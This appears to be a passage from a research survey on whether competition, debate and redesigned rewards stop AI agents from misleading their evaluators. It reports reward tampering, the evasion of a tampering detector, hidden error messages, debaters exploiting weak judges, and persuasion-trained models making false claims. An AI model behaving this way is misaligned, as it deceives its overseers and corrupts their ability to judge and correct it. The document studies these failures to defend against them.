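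The evaluator doesn't have to know how many runs there were, or be suspicious of silence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, because unravelling already brings the information out. An unsophisticated decision-maker does need competition, but it is enough only in some cases, such as when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

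Competing agents can share an interest in withholding information from the evaluator. Suppose two agents each recommend a different paid software library, and both know that a free one would work better. Each will point out the faults of the other's library, but neither will mention the free one. The evaluator would have to ask why neither agent had compared the paid libraries with free alternatives, which requires the scepticism that competition was meant to replace.

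The critic also needs the same evidence. In the earlier example, the agent has evidence three-quarters of the time and the evaluator naively grades silence at 0.5, so hiding bad results raises the agent's average grade from 0.5 to 0.594. A critic that always gets a copy of the evidence removes this gain. If it gets a copy only half the time, the average is still 0.547.

### When competition reveals at least as much as collusion

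An agent can also limit what anyone knows by choosing weak tests in advance. The best such policy in the running example gets 60 jobs in 100 approved, of which 30 are sound. A critic that can add its own tests could respond by certifying just one of the 30 sound jobs. The evaluator then approves that job and rejects the other 59, because only 29 of them are sound. The first agent can reply by exposing one unsound job, which leaves 29 sound jobs among 58, and the evaluator approves all 58. Each agent can keep reversing the other's gain by revealing the truth about one more job, so in the only equilibrium the evaluator knows the truth about all 100.

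*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) gives the general condition under which agents never reveal strictly less in equilibrium than they would by colluding to maximise their combined reward. Whatever signals the others have chosen, each agent must be able to produce, by itself, any more informative outcome that the group could produce. If the agents did reveal strictly less, then, apart from ties, at least one of them would earn more under the collusive outcome and could reach it alone by adding information. Gentzkow and Kamenica also prove that the condition is necessary for the result to hold for all possible preferences.

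This guarantee is modest when the agents want the same thing. If both want approval, they would collude by using the 60 per cent policy, and competition may reveal no more than that policy does.

The condition fails when pieces of evidence are useful only together. Suppose a repair is sound only if two modules use the same data format, which happens 30 per cent of the time. The author knows one module's format and a reviewer knows the other's, and neither format alone changes the evaluator's belief. The author earns 1 from an approval, and the reviewer loses 0.5. If they pooled their rewards, they would report both formats, and the evaluator would approve the 30 sound repairs in every 100. With separate rewards, the reviewer stays silent and the author can't supply the missing format, so the evaluator learns nothing about whether the repair is sound.

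According to *Collective Sampling* (2023), for every equilibrium in which senders add information over time, the version where they all choose at once has an equilibrium that is at least as informative. In a laboratory test, *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), two senders revealed more than one did and receivers earned more, but the senders did not reveal everything.

### Agents whose biases average out

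Two agents with exactly opposite goals are a special case. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a person who consults several AI models, none of which shares the person's goals. Each developer commits to a rule for how its model converses. The person knows these rules, talks to the models and then chooses an action $a$, whose value depends on an unknown state $y$.

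Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the agents' payoffs $U_i$ comes close to the person's own payoff $u$. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the agents' payoffs. In symbols, there must be non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and state

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical models, each of which favours its sponsor's drugs. If every drug company has a model, the biases cancel and the average reflects only what is best for the patient.

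They also describe a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, whose payoffs carry over to the running example:

| | Approve sound job | Approve unsound job | Reject sound job | Reject unsound job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that wants approval | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent that wants rejection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Evaluator | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first agent wants approval even for unsound work, and the second wants rejection even for sound work, but the average of their payoffs equals the evaluator's payoff, so $\varepsilon$ is 0. If the first agent used the 60 per cent policy and the second did nothing, the second would get 0.8 per job. The second agent reveals which jobs are unsound because doing so raises its payoff to 1.4.

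The theorem covers every Nash equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In all of them, the evaluator's average payoff is at most $2\varepsilon$ below what a perfectly aligned agent would have provided. To prove this, suppose each agent considers switching to the rule a perfectly aligned agent would use. In equilibrium, no agent would gain from switching, so the average of their payoffs, weighted by $w_i$, wouldn't increase either. This average is within $\varepsilon$ of the evaluator's payoff both before and after the switch, so the evaluator could gain at most $2\varepsilon$.

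The argument requires the switch to have the same effect whichever agent makes it. This holds if an aligned agent could show the evaluator the best action, because the evaluator would then take that action whichever agent recommended it. It also holds if the evaluator tries all the agents and uses only the best one. In another version, the evaluator chooses partly at random, but still has to form correct beliefs from what the agents say.

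The benefit of hearing from two agents comes from each agent's response to the other. If both agents in the table planned as though they were alone, the first would use the 60 per cent policy, and the second would reveal nothing, since the evaluator already rejects jobs at the prior. The evaluator would then be right 70 times in 100, the same as with no information.

The theorem also requires the agents' payoffs to depend a little on the truth. Suppose the first agent earns 1 from any approval and the second earns 1 from any rejection. No weighted average of these payoffs distinguishes sound jobs from unsound ones, so $\varepsilon$ can't be below 0.25. The guarantee then falls to 0.5, which the evaluator would get by being wrong about every job. But by the previous two arguments, these agents can reveal everything, so the convex-hull condition is sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary.

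### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested the condition by asking a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then again under 100 rewordings of the prompt. The original judgements represented the human, and each rewording represented an agent. The best non-negative weighted combination of the agents had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single agent. With film ratings from real people, it had about 75 per cent less. A simple average of the agents did worse than the best single agent on the films, so the weights matter. In opinion polls, combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than any one model did.

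These results make the assumption more plausible, but they measure average error, whereas the theorem needs a bound for every action and state. The 100 agents were also all the same model with different prompts, so the experiments provide little evidence about how competing companies' models differ.

A separate simulation computed equilibria for groups of up to six agents, with the user picking the best one. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually gained substantially when a second agent joined the first. The agents were tables of payoffs, not language models that had to learn how to compete.

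### Copies, collusion and computation

Adding a second copy of the same model may add no competition. If each copy's payoff is approval, every weighted average of their payoffs is also approval. Collina and colleagues show that a large number of models will together satisfy the condition if their errors are independent and average to zero. For two actions and two states, their formula requires 254 models to make $\varepsilon$ at most 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. That bound is cautious, but independence is the bigger problem. If every model's payoff gives too much weight to confident answers, every weighted average does too, however many models there are.

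One remedy is to give the copies opposite rewards, since two agents can start from the same model and still be trained towards different goals. The copies would still share blind spots, though, and a critic can't report a fault that neither copy notices. This is consistent with the theorem, because the perfectly aligned agent in it knows only what the real agents know.

Collusion is a separate problem, because a Nash equilibrium rules out gains when one agent changes its behaviour alone, but not when two change together. Suppose two agents take turns as author and critic, and an evaluator approves whatever the critic doesn't challenge. An author earns 1 for an approval, and a critic earns 0.5 for exposing an unsound job. Over two unsound jobs, each agent earns 0.5 if both are honest critics and 1 if both stay silent. Raising the critic's reward above 1 would remove the gain from silence,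 but the developer would also need to stop critics from inventing faults.

Agents may also fail to find an equilibrium. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that computing one sender's best response to another is NP-hard, even approximately and with only two senders, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The problem is hard because a sender needs a single signalling policy that works for all the different beliefs the other sender's messages could give the receiver. Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general. Under fairly mild conditions, there is an equilibrium in which every sender reveals the best action, because no sender can hide what the others reveal. But Hossain and colleagues used neural networks to find approximate, local equilibria that every sender preferred to full disclosure.

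These are worst-case results, and small games like the one in the table are easy to solve. Collina and colleagues accept that the game their agents play is too complex for this behaviour to be realistic, and name more robust protocols as the next step.

### Competing for an audience

Competition can also make agents less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model simulated twenty people, who compared two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Training then favoured the message that the majority preferred.

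El and Zou used another model to check the messages for five kinds of harmful content, such as false product claims and disinformation. The rate rose after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. For example, the proportion of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent under one training method. The exception was the proportion for Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Most of the rates were low, but the persuasive effect carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

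The main difference from the theory is that neither competitor could gain by exposing the other. The audience saw only the finished messages and had no product description or article to check them against. Each model was rewarded for being chosen, whether or not its message was true, and neither could reply to the other. The models were competing in cheap talk, and the audience didn't know how training had changed their messages. A critic with access to the product description and a reward for finding false claims would gain by exposing them, but El and Zou didn't test one.

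### Debate

AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, does allow the agents to reply to each other. Two agents argue for different answers, a judge picks the winner, and each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. The agents' rewards depend only on winning, so the convex-hull theorem offers no useful guarantee. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending it, but whether this is true depends on what the judge can check.

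The experiments broadly fit this account. In reading tasks where only the debaters have the text, debate can beat a single adviser by showing the judge evidence from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors people make with a single adviser happen because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. These comparisons give debate some advantage, since the experimenters made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, while a debate always includes someone arguing for the right one.

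*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate led people to correct their judgements but did not have this effect on weaker AI models. Each person judged only one debate, so that earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict. This difference matters for training, where a model usually has to do the judging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports better results from training against a deliberately weakened model judge. Adding a critic kept the judge more accurate than showing it the answer alone, and letting the first agent reply to the critic helped further. With a stronger judge, the reply made no difference.

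Debaters can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to win this way. An opponent can correct a false claim about the work, but it has no reason to correct a mistake by the judge that it can also exploit.

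## Rewards that the agent cannot raise by changing a belief

When a debater wins by exploiting the judge's mistakes, training reinforces that behavior because the verdict is the reward. Changing what the reward depends on could remove the incentive to exploit those mistakes, even if the judge stays just as easy to mislead.

### The arrows between an action and its grade

A *causal influence diagram* shows how an agent's decision leads to its reward. It has nodes for the decision, the reward and the relevant things in between, and an arrow means that one node directly affects another. For a coding agent, arrows run from the action to the quality of the work, then to the evidence, the evaluator's belief and finally the grade. Another arrow runs directly from the action to the evidence, because the agent can delete an error message or write a flattering summary without changing the work.

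Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define when an agent has a reason to control something. Suppose the agent takes its best action, but one variable $X$ responds as though the agent had taken some other action $d$. Let $U$ be the agent's reward and $U_{X_d}$ its reward in this imagined case. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, under every optimal policy,

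$$E[U_{X_d}] \ne E[U]$$

In the earlier CUDA example, the human judged a failed installation with a hidden error to be worth −2. If the agent had still hidden the error but the human had believed what normal logging would have led them to believe, they would have judged the same failure to be worth −4. Changing only the belief changes the reward, so this agent has an instrumental control incentive on the belief.

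Everitt and colleagues prove that the path test mentioned earlier is exact, meaning that a diagram allows such an incentive on $X$ if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. For a graded agent, every such chain runs through the grader's belief, so a remedy can't simply delete the arrow into or out of the belief, because that would remove the reward for good work along with the reward for deception.

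Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. It can get more clicks by choosing suitable posts, but also by making the user's opinions more extreme and so more predictable. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but still has a reason to choose posts that suit those original preferences. The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts, so a developer might train the model on posts offered one at a time.

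When developers using RLHF freeze the reward model while training the agent, the agent can't change the standards by which its work is scored. But it still controls much of the reward model's input, and the frozen standards include any mistakes the original graders made.

### Scoring an action as though the belief had not moved

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this approach. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to define a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. To score an action $a$, the developer picks a default action $\bar a$, works out what the delicate part $Z$ would have been under the default, and calculates the reward as though $Z$ had that value:

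$$\text{score}(a) = E[U(a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

This removes every chain of arrows from the action to the delicate part, but leaves the rest of the diagram alone.

In the simplest demonstration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate and the default leaves them on the path, the short path is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one. The agent does take the short path if the person has already fallen in for some other reason.

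The effect on a graded agent depends on what the developer declares delicate. If it is the evaluator's whole belief about a job, that belief stays at the prior of 0.3 whatever the agent does, so good and bad work score the same. The developer could instead declare only the evaluator's way of interpreting test results delicate. In the earlier framing example, a failed test should have lowered the belief to 0.05, but the agent's explanation raised it to 0.505 and won approval. Scoring the job as though the agent had offered no explanation would keep the belief at 0.05. A developer could do this by giving a separate grader the test results without the agent's comments. However, true explanations would no longer count either, and the agent could still tailor its code to the tests.

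It is harder to work out what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the developer can't learn this from experiments when effects extend beyond one step, and so needs a simulator or further assumptions. They propose simulating a trustworthy policy, writing a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or holding that part at its current value. Whichever method the developer uses, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly.

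Removing the incentive keeps the delicate part unharmed only if that part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it rarely damage it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, even when the system chose topics at random. Similarly, a language model with no incentive to mislead its graders might still mislead them because it picked up a confident style from its training text.

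### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Decoupled approval* separates the action an agent takes from the action a supervisor judges. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) designed it for agents that can tamper with the feedback itself, for instance by altering the recorded score. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely depending on the supervisor's answer.

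Suppose an agent can work honestly or tamper. The supervisor scores honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the recorded score. The agent currently does each half the time.

| Average recorded score | Honest work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled, when tampering raises every score | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled, when tampering raises only scores for tampering | 1 | 5 |

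Ordinary training reinforces tampering. With decoupling, the agent still tampers half the time at first, but this raises the score of either query by 5 on average. Honest work therefore still scores 1 more than tampering, as the supervisor intended.

The general proof is just as short. Let $\delta(k)$ be the supervisor's approval of query $k$, $c$ the corruption caused by the action taken, and $\nabla \log \pi(k)$ the direction that makes the policy $\pi$ choose $k$ more often. Because the action and the query are independent, the average update is

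$$E[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = E[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + E[c]\;E[\nabla\log\pi(k)]$$

The probabilities of all possible queries always add up to 1, so the last factor is zero and the corruption drops out. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, this is a path-specific objective whose default is a second draw from the agent's own policy.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks recorded the feedback, so an agent could tamper with it by pushing a block. An ordinary agent tampered in 78 per cent of episodes and collected almost no apples. An agent that looked only one step ahead and was trained on approval of its own actions tampered in 18 per cent. Decoupling reduced the rate to 6 per cent, the same as for an agent whose training feedback nobody could corrupt. Most of the improvement therefore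 came from the one-step approval. The simulated supervisor was unusually good, because they built it from an agent trained on the true rewards.

The same experiment shows why they didn't rely on a penalty. They trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by an earlier agent, then penalised a new agent whenever the detector raised an alarm. The new agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered in 84 per cent of episodes.

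The proof requires tampering to raise the score of every query equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this often fails because some actions are *self-aggrandizing*, meaning they raise the score only for queries about themselves. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that hiding error messages is good practice. In the last row of the table, if the agent tampers with probability $p$, tampering scores $10p$ on average and honest work scores 1, so training favours tampering once $p$ exceeds 0.1. An agent that starts below 0.1 moves away from tampering, which fits their suggestion that the method may still work when such actions are rare enough.

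Decoupling helps less when the grader has misunderstood the query itself. The grader has to predict the consequences of an action that the agent does not take, which may be harder than judging one it took. When a language model's action is a written answer, the grader judges the answer by reading it, so a misleading answer influences its own score even if the user receives a different one.

### Waiting for the outcome

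If the evaluator can see how the work turned out, the agent has less to gain from describing it. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) extends the analysis of incentives to games with several players and defines an incentive to signal a fact to someone. Under this definition, nobody has an incentive to signal what the other player already observes. In the paper's example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and a human shuts it down if it behaves unhelpfully. Both types then behave helpfully, so the human shuts neither down. A human who could observe the type directly would shut down the misaligned one however it behaved.

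Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to training in *RLHS* by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. They trained small Llama language models as shopping assistants. Only the assistant could see each product's features. In ordinary RLHF, a simulated customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the new method, the customer rated it after deciding what to buy and learning whether the purchase met their needs. The true value of a purchase was −1 if it didn't meet those needs. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing was worth 0.

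During training with immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the true value fell below zero. One model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two products had 8K resolution, when none did. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained models in ten shopping scenarios.

| Average result for people | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on ratings after the outcome |
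|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two models almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so collecting more ratings before that point would not have revealed the problem.

Ideally, the method removes the arrow from the customer's belief to the rating, but the belief still affects the reward indirectly, because it affects what the customer buys and therefore the outcome. The assistant still has a reason to influence the belief, but only in ways that lead to better purchases. In the running example, suppose approving a sound job turns out to be worth 1, approving an unsound one −1 and rejecting a job 0. An agent whose evaluator trusts it would average a reward of −0.4 by calling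 every job sound and 0.3 by telling the truth.

The simulated outcome comes from another language model, which can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors don't give the assistant a reason to deceive, because the simulator isn't given the conversation, so nothing the assistant says can change its predictions. This works for a shopping assistant, which doesn't make the televisions it describes. But a coding agent writes the program whose success the simulator has to predict, so it could learn to write code that the simulator wrongly predicts will work. Hiding the agent's summary from the simulator wouldn't prevent this.

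Some mistakes also have no visible outcome. In the study with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing further, so an assistant that talked someone out of a good purchase would not be corrected. Liang and colleagues note that a single simulated outcome may not capture consequences that develop over many stages. A security flaw may stay harmless for years, and a simulator that stops after a week would reward the agent for leaving it in.

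### A report that cannot lower the grade for the work

Another approach is to ask the agent what it did wrong and reward its reply separately from the work. Normally, admitting a fault lowers the grade for the work. OpenAI researchers removed that penalty in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers a request, it writes a confession, an account of how well the answer followed its instructions and policies. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the original answer.

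The judge still has to recognise honesty, but it may need much less skill than an auditor. Suppose the model has cheated. The judge accepts a true admission with probability $a$ and catches a false denial with probability $d$. Confessing then earns more than denying if

$$a > 1 - d$$

A model that admits cheating can point to the exact line of code where it cheated, so $a$ may be high. If $a$ is 0.95, the judge only has to catch more than 5 per cent of false denials, whereas an auditor who can only withdraw the approval has to catch every lie.

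The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking, a model from 2025, in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases. That total includes cases where the model behaved well, so if it had misbehaved in a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess to 22 per cent of its misbehaviour. Training made its confessions only modestly more honest, so much of the result reflects what the model would have admitted without the training if asked.

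A model can't confess to a fault it hasn't noticed, and a judge who misses the same fault will score the incomplete confession as honest. If the developer stops keeping the two rewards separate and starts to lower the reward for answers that come with a confession, the agent will again have an incentive to hide its faults. The safest use of a confession is therefore to alert a user or start an investigation, with no effect on the agent's training.

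### Crediting the grade to what the evaluator thinks happened

A developer can also let the evaluator make mistakes and correct for them afterwards. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* starts from a real case where a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball and evaluators thought it had grasped the ball. Their praise was good evidence that they valued grasping. If the learning system has accurate information about what they believed, it can reward grasping and not hovering.

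In this approach, an evaluator judges work by its features. Let $\lambda_i$ be how strongly feature $i$ is really present, $\epsilon_i$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and $R_i$ how much the evaluator values it. Then

$$\text{grade} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i$$

The system works out the values $R_i$ from the grades and the believed features, then applies them to the real features.

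Suppose an evaluator gives a program 3 points for being valid and takes off 5 for a security flaw, but misses the flaw in one valid program and gives it 3. Ordinary RLHF would treat the flaw as harmless. A system that accounts for the evaluator's mistake would learn nothing about flaws from this program, and if nobody ever spotted a flaw, it could even infer that flaws were desirable. Now suppose the evaluator spots a flaw in another valid program and gives it −2. From the difference between the two grades, the system can infer that a flaw lowers the grade by 5 points, so the first program is also worth −2.

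The evaluator therefore has to notice flaws sometimes, but doesn't have to catch every one. In general, the system can recover the true values if the real features of every possible piece of work are a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of features that the evaluator believed were present in the graded examples. If this condition fails, some of the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues found in RLHF may remain, though prior knowledge about the evaluator's values can sometimes remove it.

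The system doesn't need an exact model of how the evaluator thinks. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proves that a richer model is enough if it can represent every combination of grades and true values that the correct model allows, and if its own features meet the same condition. The paper proposes taking the real features from the internal representations of a capable language model. To model the evaluator's beliefs, a developer might use an earlier, less capable version of that language model, or prompt the capable one to think like a typical evaluator.

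The paper contains no test of this proposal, whose most speculative part is the imitation of the evaluator. A model that can predict what a person will say may still internally represent its own view of the facts rather than the person's. If it wrongly assumed that the evaluator had noticed the flaw in the first program, it would treat the 3 points as approval of the flaw, just as ordinary RLHF does.

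### Where an independent judgement can come from

Every remedy relies on some judgement that the agent can't influence. The remedies differ in where that judgement comes from and in how the agent can regain influence over it.

| Remedy | Source of the independent judgement | How the agent's influence can return |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | A prediction of what would have happened under a default action | The developer bases the prediction on people the agent has already influenced |
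| Decoupled approval | A supervisor's opinion of an action the agent did not take | The agent changes the supervisor's opinion of that kind of action |
| Grading after the outcome | Real events, or a simulator that does not see the agent's claims | The agent's own work exploits the simulator's errors |
| Confessions | A judge who can check an admission | The developer uses confessions to lower the grade for the work |
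| Modelling the evaluator's beliefs | A model that knows both the facts and what the evaluator noticed | The agent finds faults that this model misses |

A simulator or belief model will become less accurate as the agent changes if the developer never updates it. But if the developer updates it with the agent's logs, a log with a missing error message can train it to treat a failed installation as a success. The agent can then influence the reward through the training data, even though no action can affect its own score.

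Real outcomes are the best protection against this. They are often too slow or expensive to supply all the rewards, but a developer could use a small number to check the others. Suppose graders estimate the probability that each of 100 randomly chosen jobs is sound, and the developer later finds out which ones were, including those the graders would have rejected. If the graders understand the agent, their average estimate should be close to the share of sound jobs. In the earlier example, graders who had the wrong pass rate in mind gave an average estimate of 47 per cent when only 30 per cent of jobs were sound. Chance typically moves the share in a sample of 100 by about 5 percentage points, so the developer would very probably notice a gap of 17 points.

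## What a learning agent converges to

Most of the results so far describe players who work out their best strategy in advance. Training instead proceeds by trial and error, making the agent more likely to repeat behavior that earns a higher grade. An agent trained this way might settle on the same strategy as a reasoning player, settle on a different one, or not settle on one at all. Much depends on how the evaluator changes while the agent is learning.

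### Which game a training run is

In the simplest set-up, a developer fits a reward model once and then freezes it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that an agent has an ordinary single-player problem when its opponent is frozen, but not when its opponent is also learning. The frozen reward model is an evaluator committed to a grading rule, so the agent only has to find out what scores best under it.

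Hart and colleagues proved that commitment makes no difference to the evaluator in evidence games, but this doesn't show that freezing a reward model is harmless. Their evaluator commits to the best rule given how the agent will respond, whereas freezing a reward model commits the evaluator to a rule that suited an earlier version of the agent. In the earlier disclosure example, grading silence at 0.5 is correct while the agent shows all its evidence, but too generous once training has taught it to hide bad results.

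Developers can also retrain the reward model between rounds. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats this as approximately a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits first and a follower responds. The agent is the leader because the reward model adapts to the data the agent's behaviour produces. But a leader benefits from its position only if it takes the follower's response into account. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard approach, in which the agent's training treats the current reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. An agent trained this way exploits the current reward model without accounting for how its behaviour will affect the next one.

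Retraining doesn't necessarily remove the gain, because the agent can then change its behaviour and make the evaluator wrong again. Suppose the grade equals the evaluator's belief that a job is sound, and at each retraining the evaluator learns the true pass rates of the agent's previous version. As before, raising the pass rate of unsound jobs from 20 to 60 per cent lifts the average grade from 0.30 to 0.47. The retrained evaluator trusts a pass less, but the agent still averages 0.38 if it now gets every unsound job through the tests. After the next retraining, the evaluator has learned that only sound jobs ever fail, so it treats a failure as proof that a job is sound. The agent can then average 0.80 by making all its unsound jobs fail, although a human grader would probably not accept failure as proof of soundness.

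Updating the evaluator more often shrinks this gap and can change who leads. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show that a decision-maker becomes the follower when it updates its model faster than the people it judges adapt. They also find cases where both sides prefer the decision-maker to follow. In the running example, however, the evaluator does much better by committing first to a stricter pass mark, provided that the agent can supply conclusive tests.

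The extreme case is an evaluator who always knows the agent's current policy. This evaluator's beliefs average to the prior throughout training, so the agent can gain only from the shape of the grade as a function of those beliefs.

| Training set-up | Who is committed | Earlier result that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | The evaluator, to a rule that suited an earlier agent | RLHF with a mistaken evaluator: the agent can exploit outdated beliefs as well as any threshold |
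| Reward model retrained between rounds | The evaluator, for one round at a time; the agent too, if its training allows for the retraining | The same within each round; close to Bayesian persuasion if the agent looks ahead and the evaluator learns its true policy |
| Evaluator who knows the current policy | No one, if the agent learns from one message at a time | Cheap talk, disclosure or signal jamming, depending on what the evaluator can check |

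### Learning to talk to a well-informed evaluator

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, analyse an evaluator who knows the agent's current policy. The agent plays Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. It sees the quality of its work, one of $K$ equally spaced values from 0 to 1, and sends one of $K$ messages. The evaluator responds with the expected quality given that message.

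The agent uses *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with a row for each quality level and a column for each message, and each entry estimates how well that message works at that level. After sending message $m$ at quality $x$ and receiving a payoff $u$, the agent adjusts one entry:

$$Q(x,m) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,m) + \alpha u$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The agent favours messages with high entries, more strictly as training goes on, and with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks a message completely at random. The evaluator knows this policy, including the rate of random experiments, but can't tell whether any particular message is an experiment.

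Suppose first that the agent and the evaluator want the same grade, and that the messages start out meaningless, so every message gets a grade of 0.5. By chance, the agent then sends one message slightly more often when quality is high. The evaluator grades that message slightly above 0.5, which suits good work but not bad work. The agent therefore learns to send it more often for good work and less often for bad, which sharpens its meaning, so the messages can't stay meaningless.

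The agent's reports may still be inexact. Calvano and colleagues prove that in every stable outcome, quality levels that share a message are adjacent, the middle level has its own message, and neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one. With 21 levels, the least informative pattern that meets these conditions leaves the middle level alone and sorts the ten levels on each side into groups of one, two, three and four. Even this pattern achieves 98 per cent of the improvement that exact reports would bring over no communication. This minimum share approaches 100 per cent as the number of levels grows.

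In 1,000 simulated runs that began with meaningless messages, the agent ended with between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent of the surplus. In another 1,000 that began with exact reports, it ended with between 98.5 and 99.7 per cent, so its reports always became slightly less informative.

### How experimenting distorts messages

The agent has to experiment in order to learn, but experiments make its messages less reliable. Suppose it reports the exact quality except when it sends a random message, which it does with probability $\varepsilon$. The evaluator's grade for the message "my work is worth $x$" is then

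$$(1-\varepsilon)\,x + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

The agent and the evaluator have identical interests throughout, and both want work worth 0.10 to get 0.10. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, an honest report gets it 0.14. If the levels are 0.05 apart, the agent could report 0.05 instead and get 0.095, which is closer. It learns to offset the evaluator's caution by making bad work sound worse than it is and good work sound better. Because the agent now also reports 0.05 for work worth 0.10, the evaluator interprets that report even more cautiously, and the levels near each end of the scale merge into groups.

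With 21 levels, exact reporting breaks down in this way once random messages exceed about 5 per cent. In the simulations, the final rate of random messages was only 0.1 per cent, but the agent experimented far more at the start and could get stuck in a pattern it learned then. When Calvano and colleagues made the early experimentation fade very slowly, the agent nearly always converged to exact reports.

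### Exaggeration that never settles

Suppose the agent wants its grade to exceed the quality of its work by a bias $b$. Calvano and colleagues prove that learning never settles down if $b$ is more than half the gap between levels, a threshold of 0.025 with 21 levels. Learning could only settle close to an equilibrium of the cheap-talk game, and none of those equilibria is stable under this kind of learning.

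In the most informative equilibrium of the earlier example with a bias of 0.1, the agent says only whether quality is above or below 0.3, and the evaluator gives 0.65 or 0.15. Work worth 0.40 gets 0.65, although the agent would prefer 0.50. The agent has 21 messages but needs only two for this equilibrium. The evaluator learns nothing from a message that the agent sends only in random experiments, so it responds with 0.50, the grade the agent wants for this work. The agent learns to use that message, and the equilibrium doesn't last. Reasoning players can avoid this because the evaluator is free to interpret an unused message in whatever way discourages its use. Using several messages interchangeably wouldn't preserve the equilibrium either, since any small difference between them would grow.

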